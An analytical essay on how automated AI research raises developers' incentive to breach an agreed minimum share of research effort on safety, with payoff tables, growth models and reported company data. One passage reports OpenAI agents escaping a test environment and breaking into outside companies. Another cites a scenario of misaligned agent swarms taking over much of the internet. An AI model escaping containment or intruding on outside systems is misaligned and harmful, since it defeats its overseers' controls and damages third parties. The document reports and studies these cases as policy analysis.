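# How automated AI research raises the payoff from breaking a safety effort floor

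## What a safety effort floor is and what breaking it gains

A safety effort floor is an agreement among rival AI developers that each will devote at least a set share, f, of its research effort to safety. At f = 20%, a developer with 1,000 researchers keeps at least 200 of them, or their equivalent, on work such as testing models for dangerous behavior or studying what happens inside them. The rest may go to capabilities work, which is research meant to make models more able. A developer breaks the floor when it moves any of the safety share to capabilities work, openly or in secret.

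The idea of a safety effort floor, an agreed minimum of effort on safety, comes from a wider debate about competition among the few companies that build the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each has reason to fear that effort spent on safety will let the others get ahead. A floor would ease that fear, because every party would bear a similar burden. It would also tempt each developer to break the agreement, since a developer gains most when its rivals keep it and it does not.

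AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, now do part of AI research, and this may change how tempting it is to break a safety effort floor. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that measures AI capabilities, reviewed internal data at Anthropic in 2026. It found that the company was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). No agreement that companies or governments had published by early December 2026 appears to set a safety effort floor. The argument about what breaking one would gain therefore rests on economic models, measurements of research automation and the record of promises that resemble a floor.

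### What the floor could count

A floor could count any of the inputs to an AI developer's research, of which researchers' time is the most familiar. Headcount is easy to report, but it becomes a worse measure of research effort as agents take over the work. Suppose a developer has 1,000 human researchers and enough agents to do the work of another 9,000. If the floor counts only people, the developer can meet a 20% floor by assigning 200 of them to safety and every agent to capabilities, even though safety then gets only 2% of all research labor.

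Counting research inference compute would close that gap. Inference means running a trained model, and research inference compute is the chips that run a developer's research agents, which is in effect its supply of AI labor. A developer can probably redirect this labor faster than it can redirect people. A human specialist in safety testing may need months to become useful at designing training methods, while a general-purpose agent can switch tasks as soon as it has new instructions.

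Experiment compute means the chips that developers use to run research experiments, such as training a small model to see whether a new method works. It excludes the chips that train the final model, run the agents or serve customers. A safety team with plenty of people and agents can still achieve little without experiment compute, so if a floor counts only labor, a developer can easily comply with it while withholding the compute the team needs.

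Someone also has to decide which projects count as safety. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may make it both safer and easier to sell. This problem has already come up at Anthropic, where a voluntary rule keeps each new frontier model out of capabilities research for 14 days after training but exempts safety work. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the software blog Tech Trenches, objects that the company itself draws the line between the two kinds of work. The objection would also apply to a floor, which a developer could breach by relabeling projects without reassigning any people or chips.

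### How a floor differs from pacing and from a pause

A safety effort floor sets the minimum share of a developer's research effort that must go to safety, but it doesn't limit the total. If a developer under a 20% floor doubles its research budget and keeps the same split, it doubles both its safety work and its capabilities work. It may advance capabilities as fast as the remaining 80% allows.

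Pacing means that developers deliberately hold capability progress to a rate that safety work can match. In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), says that companies should take adequate time to align and safeguard their models and that outside evaluators should confirm it. He does not mean that training or technical progress should halt. A pause, by contrast, stops a defined activity altogether, such as training models above a certain size.

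To break a pause, a developer has to do something the agreement forbids, such as a large training run, which leaves traces. But it can break a floor just by changing the proportions of its permitted activities.

Some proposals fall between a floor and a speed limit. In a second essay in November 2026, Amodei outlined legislation for pacing the most capable models. UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, a Chinese-language account, says the law could either cap the compute that companies use to raise capabilities or forbid them to train or deploy models past certain capability levels without matching safeguards. Amodei leans toward the second version. A cap on capabilities compute would work much like a floor if the law set it as a share of all research compute, since limiting capabilities to 80% leaves at least 20% for other things, though those need not be safety. It would work as a speed limit if the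 law set it as a fixed quantity of chips.

### The nearest real cases

The closest thing to a floor that any leading developer has announced was a promise OpenAI made on its own in July 2023. It set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people, and promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Less than a year later, after both of the team's leaders had resigned, OpenAI disbanded it. In a Fortune report, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cited a half-dozen people familiar with the team's work who said it never received anything close to the promised amount. They said leadership repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, including requests for the spare capacity that researchers could ask for between quarterly budgets.

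These sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. But Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, wrote publicly after resigning that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". A later and more precise figure comes secondhand from daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, which summarizes a New Yorker investigation as finding that the team received 1–2% of compute. The accounts agree that the team received far less compute than promised, but they are weaker evidence of exactly how much less.

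The wording of the promise made it hard to enforce even within the company. One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, or 5% a year, or a percent or two for three years with the bulk in the fourth. On the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing for three years without technically breaking its promise. The promise also referred to compute secured by July 2023, so the promised share of OpenAI's total compute would shrink as the company bought more chips. If a developer's compute grows fivefold, 20% of the original stock is 4% of the new one. A working floor would have to apply to current effort and state the period over which a developer must meet it.

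OpenAI's promise also did not bind its rivals. The public statements of 2026 are closer to a floor in that they concern coordination among companies, but none of them sets a share for safety. *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement from July 2026, asks only for US backing of international work on the technical methods and rules that pacing automated AI development would require. By one published count, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed it. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They are asking a government because each company and country faces "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone.

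Amodei's September essay then proposed three steps. Companies would first admit embedded evaluators, outside inspectors with access like that of employees. Companies in democratic countries would then coordinate on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress", with government help where the law requires it. Lastly, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators. Amodei writes that the company has always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks. A safety effort floor would set a minimum for that kind of fraction, but he gives no number.

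Within nine hours, Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed the essay. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, noted that they had yet to agree on what "slow" means. He also quoted Amodei's caveat that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows. A floor is similarly limited because it does not restrain developers outside it.

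On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* describes the accord's four voluntary commitments: internal controls that monitor models in training and deployment, an internal team to oversee the controls, an outside assessment, and a board committee to receive the results. All four concern how a company supervises its models, so a company could adopt them all while halving its safety research.

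The wording is also loose. A former negotiator for the US committee that reviews foreign investment noted in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that the companies "believe" each of them "should" implement the controls. They use the firmer "will" only when promising to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The companies could in principle negotiate a floor at those meetings, but they might hesitate because of a lawsuit, reported by the Center for AI Safety, that accuses four of them of breaking antitrust law by agreeing to slow the improvement of their products.

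In early December the White House announced dates for carrying out the Accord. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the signatories committed to having "minimum internal standards for internal controls" in place by 31 January 2027. The minimum applies to these controls, and none of the reported milestones sets a share of people or compute for safety.

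Anthropic had meanwhile moved some effort toward safety by itself. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company was delaying pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from capabilities work to alignment, security and related teams, and that more than 100 other employees were in transition. A developer breaking a safety effort floor would move staff in the opposite direction, and Anthropic's change shows that a developer can shift a sizeable group between the two kinds of work within months. Outsiders can check little about such changes. Tech Trenches observes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one.

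### The prisoner's dilemma between two developers

In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither defects than if both do. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applies the term to the AI race because everyone may be safer if all companies slow down together, but a company that slows down alone risks losing.

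Two developers, Alder and Birch, have agreed to a floor, and each faces the dilemma of whether to breach it. The numbers here are invented, and a unit might stand for a billion dollars of value to the company. A developer that breaches alone gains a lead worth 10, and its rival loses 10 by falling behind. If both breach, neither gets ahead. A developer that breaches loses 2, because its own safety work was useful to it. Each breach also raises the risk of a catastrophe, and that added risk costs each company 3, whoever breached.

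| | Birch keeps the floor | Birch breaches |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder keeps the floor** | Alder 0, Birch 0 | Alder −13, Birch +5 |
| **Alder breaches** | Alder +5, Birch −13 | Alder −8, Birch −8 |

Breaching the floor improves Alder's position by 5 whether Birch keeps the floor (from 0 to +5) or breaches it (from −13 to −8). The same holds for Birch, so if each developer follows its own interest, both end at −8 when they could have stayed at 0.

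If the lead were worth only 4, a breach would leave Alder worse off by 1 in either column, and both developers would keep the floor without any enforcement. Competition produces the dilemma only when the lead is worth more to a developer than it loses from the safety work and the added risk combined. The table shows a single simultaneous decision, but real developers would decide repeatedly and could react to each other.

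### The net gain from a breach

The example contains most of the accounting that a developer tempted to breach would have to do. In full:

**net gain = value of the capability lead − the safety work's value to the firm − the firm's part of any added catastrophe risk − what the firm loses when rivals respond**

The value of the capability lead depends on how much extra progress the freed effort produces and on what being ahead is worth. The extra progress can be measured in months of ordinary progress, where one month is the amount a developer achieves in a calendar month at the pace before AI sped up research. Small leads matter in this industry. In WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei calls a six-week delay "substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In its share prospectus, which Tech Trenches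 quotes, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Companies have a legal reason to list every conceivable risk in a prospectus, so the warning is weak evidence of the size of the effect, but it confirms that Anthropic sees a trade-off.

A firm that breaks the floor gains a lead but loses safety work it would have wanted anyway. Customers pay for models that behave predictably, and a safety failure can delay research. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause its model training, Axios reports. Safety may also help with hiring. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices,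 and that rivals took more interest in those practices after hearing this from candidates. A developer that values these benefits highly would do much of the work the floor requires without any agreement, so only the work beyond that is a burden.

Most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people outside the firm. Amodei's September essay describes a worry that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A firm whose breach made such an event slightly more likely would count its own expected losses, including lawsuits and the loss of its business, and could ignore everyone else's. If its own expected losses are large enough, the firm prefers to keep to the floor even when it could break it unnoticed.

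The last deduction is for rivals' responses. Rivals may breach the floor in turn, complain to a regulator or withdraw from other forms of cooperation. In the example, Alder gains 5 as long as Birch keeps the floor and loses 8 once Birch breaches too, so Birch's response can lower Alder's payoff by as much as 13. How much of that reduction Alder bears depends on the detection lag, L, which is the time from a breach until rivals learn of it and respond. A lead that Alder builds in the meantime may also outlast the response.

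Developers may be more tempted to break the floor as AI takes over research, because a lead becomes more valuable. When agents do much of the work, a more capable model is also a better researcher, so extra capabilities work today speeds up capabilities work in the following months. Delays also sacrifice more progress. A developer working at twice its former pace loses as much progress in a six-week delay as it used to lose in a twelve-week one. According to the thesis, the temptation rises most steeply near the full automation threshold, the point at which AI can do every research task at least as well and as cheaply as human researchers, because people then no longer slow the rest of the process.

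Even a moderate rise in the lead's value can greatly increase the net gain, which is what remains after the deductions. If Alder's lead becomes worth 20 instead of 10 while everything else stays the same, the net gain from breaching alone triples from 5 to 15. Other values may well change too, however. Faster progress with less safety work could raise the risk of catastrophe, and with it the firm's own share of the expected harm.

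The main objection is that research needs experiments, and experiments need chips. A developer that moves thousands of agents from safety to capabilities gets thousands more ideas to test, but if its experiment compute is already fully in use, most of those ideas have to wait. The extra labor would then add little progress however capable the agents are, and the lead gained by breaking the floor could stay small even under full automation. This objection is strongest when the floor covers only researchers and agents. It is weaker when the floor also reserves experiment compute for safety, because breaking the floor then gives the capabilities teams more chips as well as more labor.

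## How much research effort a breach frees

A developer that meets a safety effort floor by spending a fraction f of its research effort on safety has 1 − f left for capabilities work. If it abandons the floor entirely, its capabilities effort grows by a factor of 1/(1 − f). With a 20% floor, the factor is 1/0.8, or 1.25. Capabilities effort grows by 25% rather than 20% because the freed fifth is added to a base of four fifths.

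Suppose that progress is proportional to effort and that better models do not yet make research faster. Alder and Birch, the two developers in the earlier example, are level when Alder secretly breaches a 20% floor. Birch needs four months to find out and respond. In that time, Alder does as much capabilities work as it would have done in five months under the floor, which puts it one month ahead. If Birch then breaches as well, both move at the same pace and Alder keeps its one-month lead.

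The gain from a breach rises faster than the floor. A complete breach adds 11% to capabilities effort under a 10% floor, 25% under a 20% floor and 100% under a 50% floor, so the same four months would yield leads of about two weeks, one month and four months. A stricter floor therefore protects more safety work but also gives each developer more to gain by breaching it.

### Why extra parallel work brings less

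Adding 25% more parallel effort to research rarely makes it 25% faster. Teams duplicate each other's work, some experiments have to wait for the results of others, and a developer that has already staffed its best projects will put extra people on weaker ones.

Economists express this with an exponent. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a model of innovation that Jones published in 1995. For AI, its usual form is:

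**rate of improvement in A = R^λ × A^(1 − β)**

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, and R is research effort. The exponent β describes how much harder improvements become to find as A rises, and λ describes how much extra effort adds at a given moment. A changes little during a short breach, so λ matters most. If effort rises by a factor of 1.25, progress speeds up by a factor of 1.25 to the power λ. With λ at 0.5, progress is 11.8% faster, and Alder's four-month breach yields about half a month of extra progress instead of a month.

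The value 0.5 is a round number for illustration, but published estimates are similar. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, uses 0.6 for a rise in all research inputs together. For labor alone it uses 0.3, because it attributes half of software progress to labor and half to experiment compute, and it gives a plausible range of 0.15 to 0.6. The paper describes its results as "significantly influenced by guesswork and subjective judgement".

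It also distinguishes between more researchers and faster ones. In its model, 30 times as many researchers make software progress 2.8 times as fast, while researchers who think 30 times as fast make it 5.5 times as fast. A breach mainly supplies more workers, but a developer could use some of the freed chips to finish each task sooner. OpenAI's launch post *GPT‑5.6* (2026) describes a setting that puts four agents to work on one task. On three benchmarks, adding agents gave better results in less time. Research projects are probably harder to divide up than benchmark questions, so this is weak evidence that a developer could speed up research by adding agents.

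Even for faster workers, people close to the subject disagree widely about the returns to research labor. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses that speeding up research labor about fivefold would double overall AI progress. It disputes an Anthropic estimate that implies doubling progress would take a roughly 40-fold speed-up. If progress scaled as a constant power of research labor, the exponent would be about 0.43 on Redwood's guess and 0.19 on Anthropic's estimate. A 25% increase in labor would then speed up progress by about 10% or 4%, respectively.

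### What faster research does to the lead

AI can also speed up both developers equally, which changes how much capability a month's lead represents. The lead from a breach is:

**lead = L × s × g**

L is the detection lag in calendar months, and s is the speed-up factor, the number of months of ordinary progress a developer makes in one calendar month. The proportional gain in pace is g = (1/(1 − f))^λ − 1. The result is in months of ordinary progress.

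With L at 4, s at 4 and g at 0.25, Alder's lead is four months of ordinary progress. In calendar time it is still one month, because Birch is also moving four times as fast as before and needs a month to reach Alder's current position. The table gives illustrative results for a complete four-month breach of a 20% floor.

| Exponent λ | Gain in pace | Lead in calendar months | Lead in months of ordinary progress at s = 4 |
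|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (proportional) | 25% | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.6 | 14.3% | 0.6 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 11.8% | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| 0.3 | 6.9% | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| 0.15 | 3.4% | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Whether the speed-up makes a breach more tempting depends on how Alder benefits from a lead. If Alder wants to release a certain product before Birch does, the calendar lead matters, and a higher s doesn't increase it. But if Alder's profit depends on how much better its model is when customers compare the two, the capability gap matters, and that gap is four times as large at s = 4 as at s = 1.

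Multiplying by s only scales the lead. The formula assumes that both developers have the same s throughout the breach. If Alder's extra progress gave it better research agents, and so a higher s than Birch's, the lead would also compound.

### From a share of staff to a share of agents

While people did all the research, a developer could add research effort only by hiring, and a safety effort floor kept part of its staff off capabilities work. Total staff at the leading developers grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, according to estimates by the research group Epoch AI that Cunningham and colleagues cite. At that rate, a developer needs roughly two and a half to four months to grow its staff by 25%. Breaching a 20% floor would enlarge its capabilities teams by the same 25% immediately, though retraining would delay part of the benefit. If 200 safety researchers joined 800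 capabilities researchers and were half as productive for four months, capabilities effort would rise by only 12.5% during that time. If progress is proportional to effort, the developer would end the four months two weeks ahead of where it would otherwise have been.

Agents avoid most of this loss. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) points out that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher, and vice versa. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an example Anthropic gave in April 2026. Nine Claude agents worked on an open-ended safety problem for a total of 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. They closed 97% of the performance gap on the task, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. Anthropic ran this demonstration itself, and the problem had a numerical score, so agents may do worse on safety questions where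 success is harder to measure.

Agents already supply a large amount of labor, at least as measured by running time. OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026, its research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, the agents' total was lower than the humans'.

If an agent-workday counts as equal to a human one, a developer with that ratio and 1,000 researchers has 4,100 workdays of labor a day. A 20% floor reserves 820 of these for safety, for example 200 from people and 620 from agents. If the developer moves the safety agents to capabilities work but reassigns no people, capabilities labor rises 19%, from 3,280 to 3,900 workdays a day, and safety loses about three quarters of its labor.

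Counting an agent workday as equal to a human workday overstates what agents can currently do. Over the six months before OpenAI's report, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Agents also did very little high-level planning. The capabilities researchers would therefore have to direct the 620 extra agents, and they may have little attention to spare. This should become less of a constraint as agents need less direction.

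The supply of agent labor is growing quickly, but its size is harder to establish. In its July launch post, OpenAI wrote that the share of research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Most of this inference runs coding agents for the company's own staff, so it should track research inference compute fairly closely. OpenAI did not say how large the share was. To grow 100-fold, it must have started at 1% or less, and it could have ended anywhere from a fraction of a percent to most of research compute. Cunningham and colleagues quote the growth figure but judge that inference probably accounts for a small part of research spending compared with staff and experiments. OpenAI cautions that such adoption figures do not measure research progress.

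OpenAI's internal use of agent tokens, the units of text that models read and write, rose about 22-fold in the same six months. At that pace, use grows by 25% in about two weeks, so a developer could get as many extra agents by expanding two weeks ahead of plan as by breaking a 20% floor. But breaking the floor still gives the developer a 25% labor advantage over a rival that is expanding equally fast, for as long as the breach lasts.

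*Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, by Soni for Reuters, reports that in August 2026, by Anthropic's own count, about 30,000 agents were busy with research and engineering at any given moment on the company's main internal platform. If a floor reserved a fifth of these agents for safety, a breach would free 6,000. It is unclear how much research this represents, since one agent may be running a long experiment while another fixes a line of code.

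Developers can also move chips between tasks quickly. On 7 August 2026, after early evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI required staff to run it in more secure research environments. In the following week, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class models for reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, fell by 59.2%, but researchers moved enough of the freed chips to other models to offset about 85% of the fall. OpenAI concluded that compute under new controls "will naturally be channeled into alternative uses". These chips moved between models rather than from safety to capabilities, but a developer breaking a floor could presumably move its chips about as quickly. OpenAI had also just shown that it could shift chips toward safety. Between 20 July and 6 August, tests of safety and security improvements used most of the chips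 allocated to Astra-class experiments.

### What developers disclose about the split

How much research effort a real breach would free depends on how developers divide their effort now, which they have not published in comparable terms. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, describes the public evidence on automated AI research as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

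Anthropic has come closest to disclosing how it splits research compute between safety and other work. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July went to safety work. Anthropic's September 2026 post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, proposes compute allocation as one of three things the public should be able to track.

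A breach might free less research effort than the simple formula implies, because a developer that wants some safety work for its own reasons would not cut it to zero. Suppose a developer that prefers to spend 6% of its research compute on safety agrees to a 20% floor, then breaks it by going back to 6%. Its capabilities compute rises from 80% of the total to 94%, a factor of 1.175, compared with 1.25 if it cut safety work to zero. If the rest of its research effort shifted in the same proportion, a four-month breach would yield a lead of about three weeks with proportional returns, or about ten days with λ at 0.5.

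Safety's true share of research at Anthropic may be higher than 6%. Soni notes that the company counted compute as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that some safety research relies more on human expertise than on chips, and that companies have no standard method for such measurements. The figure also covers a single week, months before Anthropic transferred staff to safety work.

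News outlets disagree about what another figure published by Anthropic, 12%, measures. Soni, Mint and Business Today all interpret it as safety's share of the compute for research carried out by AI. If so, safety work has a larger share of automated research than of all research, and a developer with the same pattern could free proportionally more research effort by reassigning its agents. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* instead says that AI-driven research used 12% of all research and development compute. In that case, the figure gives some indication of the size of the automated workforce, but not of how much of it works on safety. More outlets support the first reading, but this is weak evidence for it because they all rely on the same post.

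OpenAI's September report describes in detail how its researchers use agents, but it does not appear to give the share of their effort that goes to safety. The company's July launch post reported about 700,000 hours of automated red teaming, in which software searches for ways to make a model misbehave, measured in hours on one A100, an older Nvidia chip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI's computing power in 2025 equaled 1.7 million of the faster H100 chips, with roughly half going to research and development. That half could have completed all the red teaming in less than an hour. Reserving 20% of it for safety would take the equivalent of about 170,000 H100s around the clock, more than the 103,000 that Epoch AI estimates for the whole company in 2023. Red teaming is only one part of OpenAI's safety work, so the comparison does not reveal the company's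 safety share, but it shows that a large absolute figure is little help in judging whether a company meets a floor.

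## How AI feedback changes the value of a lead

A lead can compound if each improvement also gives a developer better research agents. This feedback could make a one-month lead worth far more capability in a year than it is today. But the feedback could be too weak to do this, because each improvement makes the next one harder to find.

### The feedback loop

Cunningham and colleagues model AI research as a loop. A rise in algorithmic efficiency, A, makes models more capable because the developer gets more out of the same training compute. More capable models add to research effort, which combines the work of people and agents with experiment compute. More effort raises A further, though diminishing returns weaken this feedback.

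The strength of each link in the loop is an elasticity, meaning the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. If 1% more research effort brings improvements 0.5% faster, the elasticity is 0.5. Multiplying the elasticities around the loop gives the strength of the loop as a whole. The total elasticity also includes the direct effect of A on its own progress. With the Jones model's exponents for ideas getting harder to find, β, and for extra effort, λ, it is:

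**total elasticity = (1 − β) + λ × e**

The new term, e, is the percentage by which research effort rises when A rises by 1%. It combines the effect of efficiency on capability with the effect of capability on effort.

Progress accelerates without any growth in people or chips if the total elasticity is above 1. The threshold is 1 because growth is measured as a proportion of A's current level. If A doubles and the developer then finds improvements exactly twice as fast, A keeps growing by the same percentage each month. The percentage rises only if improvements come more than twice as fast.

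Subtracting 1 from the total elasticity gives the acceleration exponent, x, which is the percentage by which A's growth rate changes when A rises by 1%:

**x = λ × e − β**

As an illustration, suppose λ and β are both 0.5. If a 1% rise in A adds 0.8% to research effort, x is −0.1, and progress slows unless the developer adds people or chips. If the same rise adds 1.2%, x is 0.1, and progress speeds up even without those additions. A modest change in how useful agents are can therefore switch progress from slowing down to speeding up.

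### Why full automation is not enough

Cunningham and colleagues disagree with the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that once machines could design better machines, "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Their reason is that ideas keep getting harder to find even when research is automated.

The simplest case is a developer whose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. In the usual model, which Ord (2026) sets out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, if AI becomes 1% more efficient to run, the same chips supply 1% more AI labor. If labor is the only input to research, e is then 1 and x is λ − β. With λ at 0.5 and β at 0.7, x is −0.2, so progress slows even though no person is holding it up. Ord regards this model as something of a lower bound, since a developer could also make its agents more intelligent, not just more efficient.

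Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, work through both outcomes in a toy model where AI does all the research. The chips can initially run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency. After two months, the same chips can therefore run two researchers. If the second doubling needs six papers and the third needs 18, they take 3 months and 4.5 months, so progress slows. If each doubling instead needs only 50% more papers than the last, the second takes 1.5 months and the third just over one, so progress accelerates. The acceleration exponent x is about −0.6 in the first case and about 0.4 in the second.

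Full automation may not be necessary either. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models a developer whose AI can do a growing share of research tasks but never all of them. Progress can still accelerate indefinitely if both that share and the work agents do per chip grow fast enough. Both are needed because a growing share alone spreads the same chips over more tasks, and if only the work per chip grows, the tasks left to people increasingly limit progress. The model leaves out experiment compute, so it may overstate how easily progress accelerates.

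The sign of x therefore matters more for a breach than whether AI has taken over every task. That sign is still uncertain, because a rough calibration by Cunningham and colleagues puts x below zero for now, while Tadepalli's estimates fall on both sides of zero.

### What happens to the lead after the breach

In the earlier example, Alder breaches a 20% floor for four months, which puts it one month ahead if progress is proportional to effort. This time, both developers keep the floor after Birch discovers the breach. Neither adds people or chips.

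Feedback does not change that one month for any value of x, because the breach speeds Alder up by the same proportion at every level of A. Alder has better agents than Birch by the end, but it would have had the same agents a month later if it had kept the floor.

After the breach, both developers follow the same growth law, meaning that a developer at a given level of A improves at a given speed, whichever developer it is. Ord calculates how long progress takes under such a law by adding up the time needed for each small gain:

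**time to go from A₁ to A₂ = ∫ dA / f(A), taken from A₁ to A₂**

Here f(A) is the speed of improvement at level A. The time needed to get from one level to another depends only on the two levels and the growth law, so Birch takes as long as Alder did. Birch therefore reaches every level one month after Alder, and Alder's calendar lead stays constant.

However, how much capability Alder gains in that month can change. If x is above zero, both developers grow faster as they advance, and the gap between them widens. If x is zero, the gap stays proportionally the same. If x is below zero, Alder slows down before Birch does, and the gap shrinks. So compounding makes a month of diverted safety work more valuable only if x is above zero.

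Suppose A initially grows at a pace that would triple it in a year, roughly in line with one published estimate that Cunningham and colleagues use. That is a continuous growth rate of 1.10 per year, whose inverse is 0.91. If x is constant and inputs are fixed, the inverse falls by x each year. With x at 0.5, it falls to 0.41 after 12 months and 0.16 after 18, so A is then growing 2.2 and 5.7 times as fast as at the start.

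The table gives Alder's advantage in A over Birch when Alder is always one calendar month ahead. The figures in brackets express the advantage in months of progress at the initial pace.

| Acceleration exponent x | At the start | After 12 months | After 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.10 times (1.0) | 1.24 times (2.3) | 1.83 times (6.6) |
| 0 | 1.10 times (1.0) | 1.10 times (1.0) | 1.10 times (1.0) |
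| −0.4 | 1.09 times (1.0) | 1.06 times (0.7) | 1.06 times (0.6) |

These differences could determine whether a breach is worthwhile. In the earlier example, Alder gained 10 from a lead, but the lost safety work and added risk reduced that gain by 5, leaving a net gain of 5. Suppose a lead's value is proportional to the months of ordinary progress it represents, and Alder benefits from it after 12 months. The lead is then worth about 23 if x is 0.5, for a net gain of about 18, and about 7 if x is −0.4, for a net gain of about 2.

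A wide enough gap might be worth more than this proportional rule implies. Ord expects self-improving AI to make a winner-take-all outcome more likely, because it would widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, warn that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. A company could gain similar rewards if its lead won it nearly all the customers in a large market. But a wider gap may add little to profit if customers won't pay for the extra ability. For example, those who use a model to summarize documents may not pay more for one that is far better at research.

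### How far to trust the example

When x is 0.5, the growth law behind the table cannot hold for long, because it would make A infinite after about 22 months. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this and treats such a result as a sign that the model must break down earlier. The 18-month figure is close enough to that point to deserve less trust than the 12-month figure.

The breakdown occurs partly because each pass through the loop takes time. Ord calls this the generation time and shows that A cannot become infinite at a finite date unless the generation time falls rapidly toward zero. Even if it doesn't, growth can still accelerate, because each generation can bring a larger proportional gain than the last. The gap between Alder and Birch can then widen too, but in steps.

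Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more. If each developer produces a new generation every three months, a one-month lead puts Alder a generation ahead for one month and level with Birch for the next two. Alder would have to use that month to benefit from its lead. Developers also improve models between large training runs, by fine-tuning them or giving them better tools, so the real gap would probably vary less.

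The example also holds people and chips fixed, but the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If both developers add chips at the same rate, Birch has more chips at each level of A than Alder had at that level, so Birch advances faster from there and Alder's calendar lead shrinks. For example, if x is zero and new chips double the pace of both developers, Alder keeps its 10% advantage in A, but Birch now needs only half a month to make it up.

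The sign of x still determines whether the capability gap widens, because both developers have the same chips at any moment and differ only in A. A general speed-up in AI progress is therefore not evidence that existing leads are compounding, since it may come from extra chips. With extra chips, a newly gained month of lead adds more capability than before, but a gap that has already opened does not grow. To tell whether leads are compounding, researchers would need to estimate how A's growth rate would have changed if people and chips had stayed constant.

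### When rivals can copy the leader

Holding the calendar lead constant assumes that Birch learns nothing from Alder. In practice, researchers change employers and talk to each other, and a new product reveals something about how its developer made it. A rival can also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one.

Chan and colleagues suggest that the spread of capabilities could help prevent any one actor from becoming too powerful. They cite a May 2026 Epoch AI analysis that found that open models lag the best closed ones by four months. Anyone can download and run an open model, so even a developer that has fallen far behind can usually catch up to within about four months of the best closed models.

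That puts a rough ceiling on how far ahead a leader can get, but it offers Birch little help against a one-month lead because Birch's own models are already better than the open ones. The ceiling also limits the lead in time, not in capability. If a four-month lag applied to A in the worked example with x at 0.5, the leader's advantage would grow from 1.5 times at the start to 2.8 times after 12 months. A developer can also use its best models internally before it releases them, so the lag behind its actual research may be longer than four months.

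Copying between leading developers would do more to reduce Alder's gain. Suppose Birch learns enough from Alder to halve the remaining calendar lead every six months, and x is again 0.5. Alder's advantage in A falls from 10% to about 6% after 12 months. Acceleration then outweighs the copying, and the advantage rises to 9% after 18 months. If Birch halves the lead every three months instead, the advantage after 18 months is only about 1%. The advantage grows when x times A's growth rate exceeds the rate at which copying closes the calendar lead.

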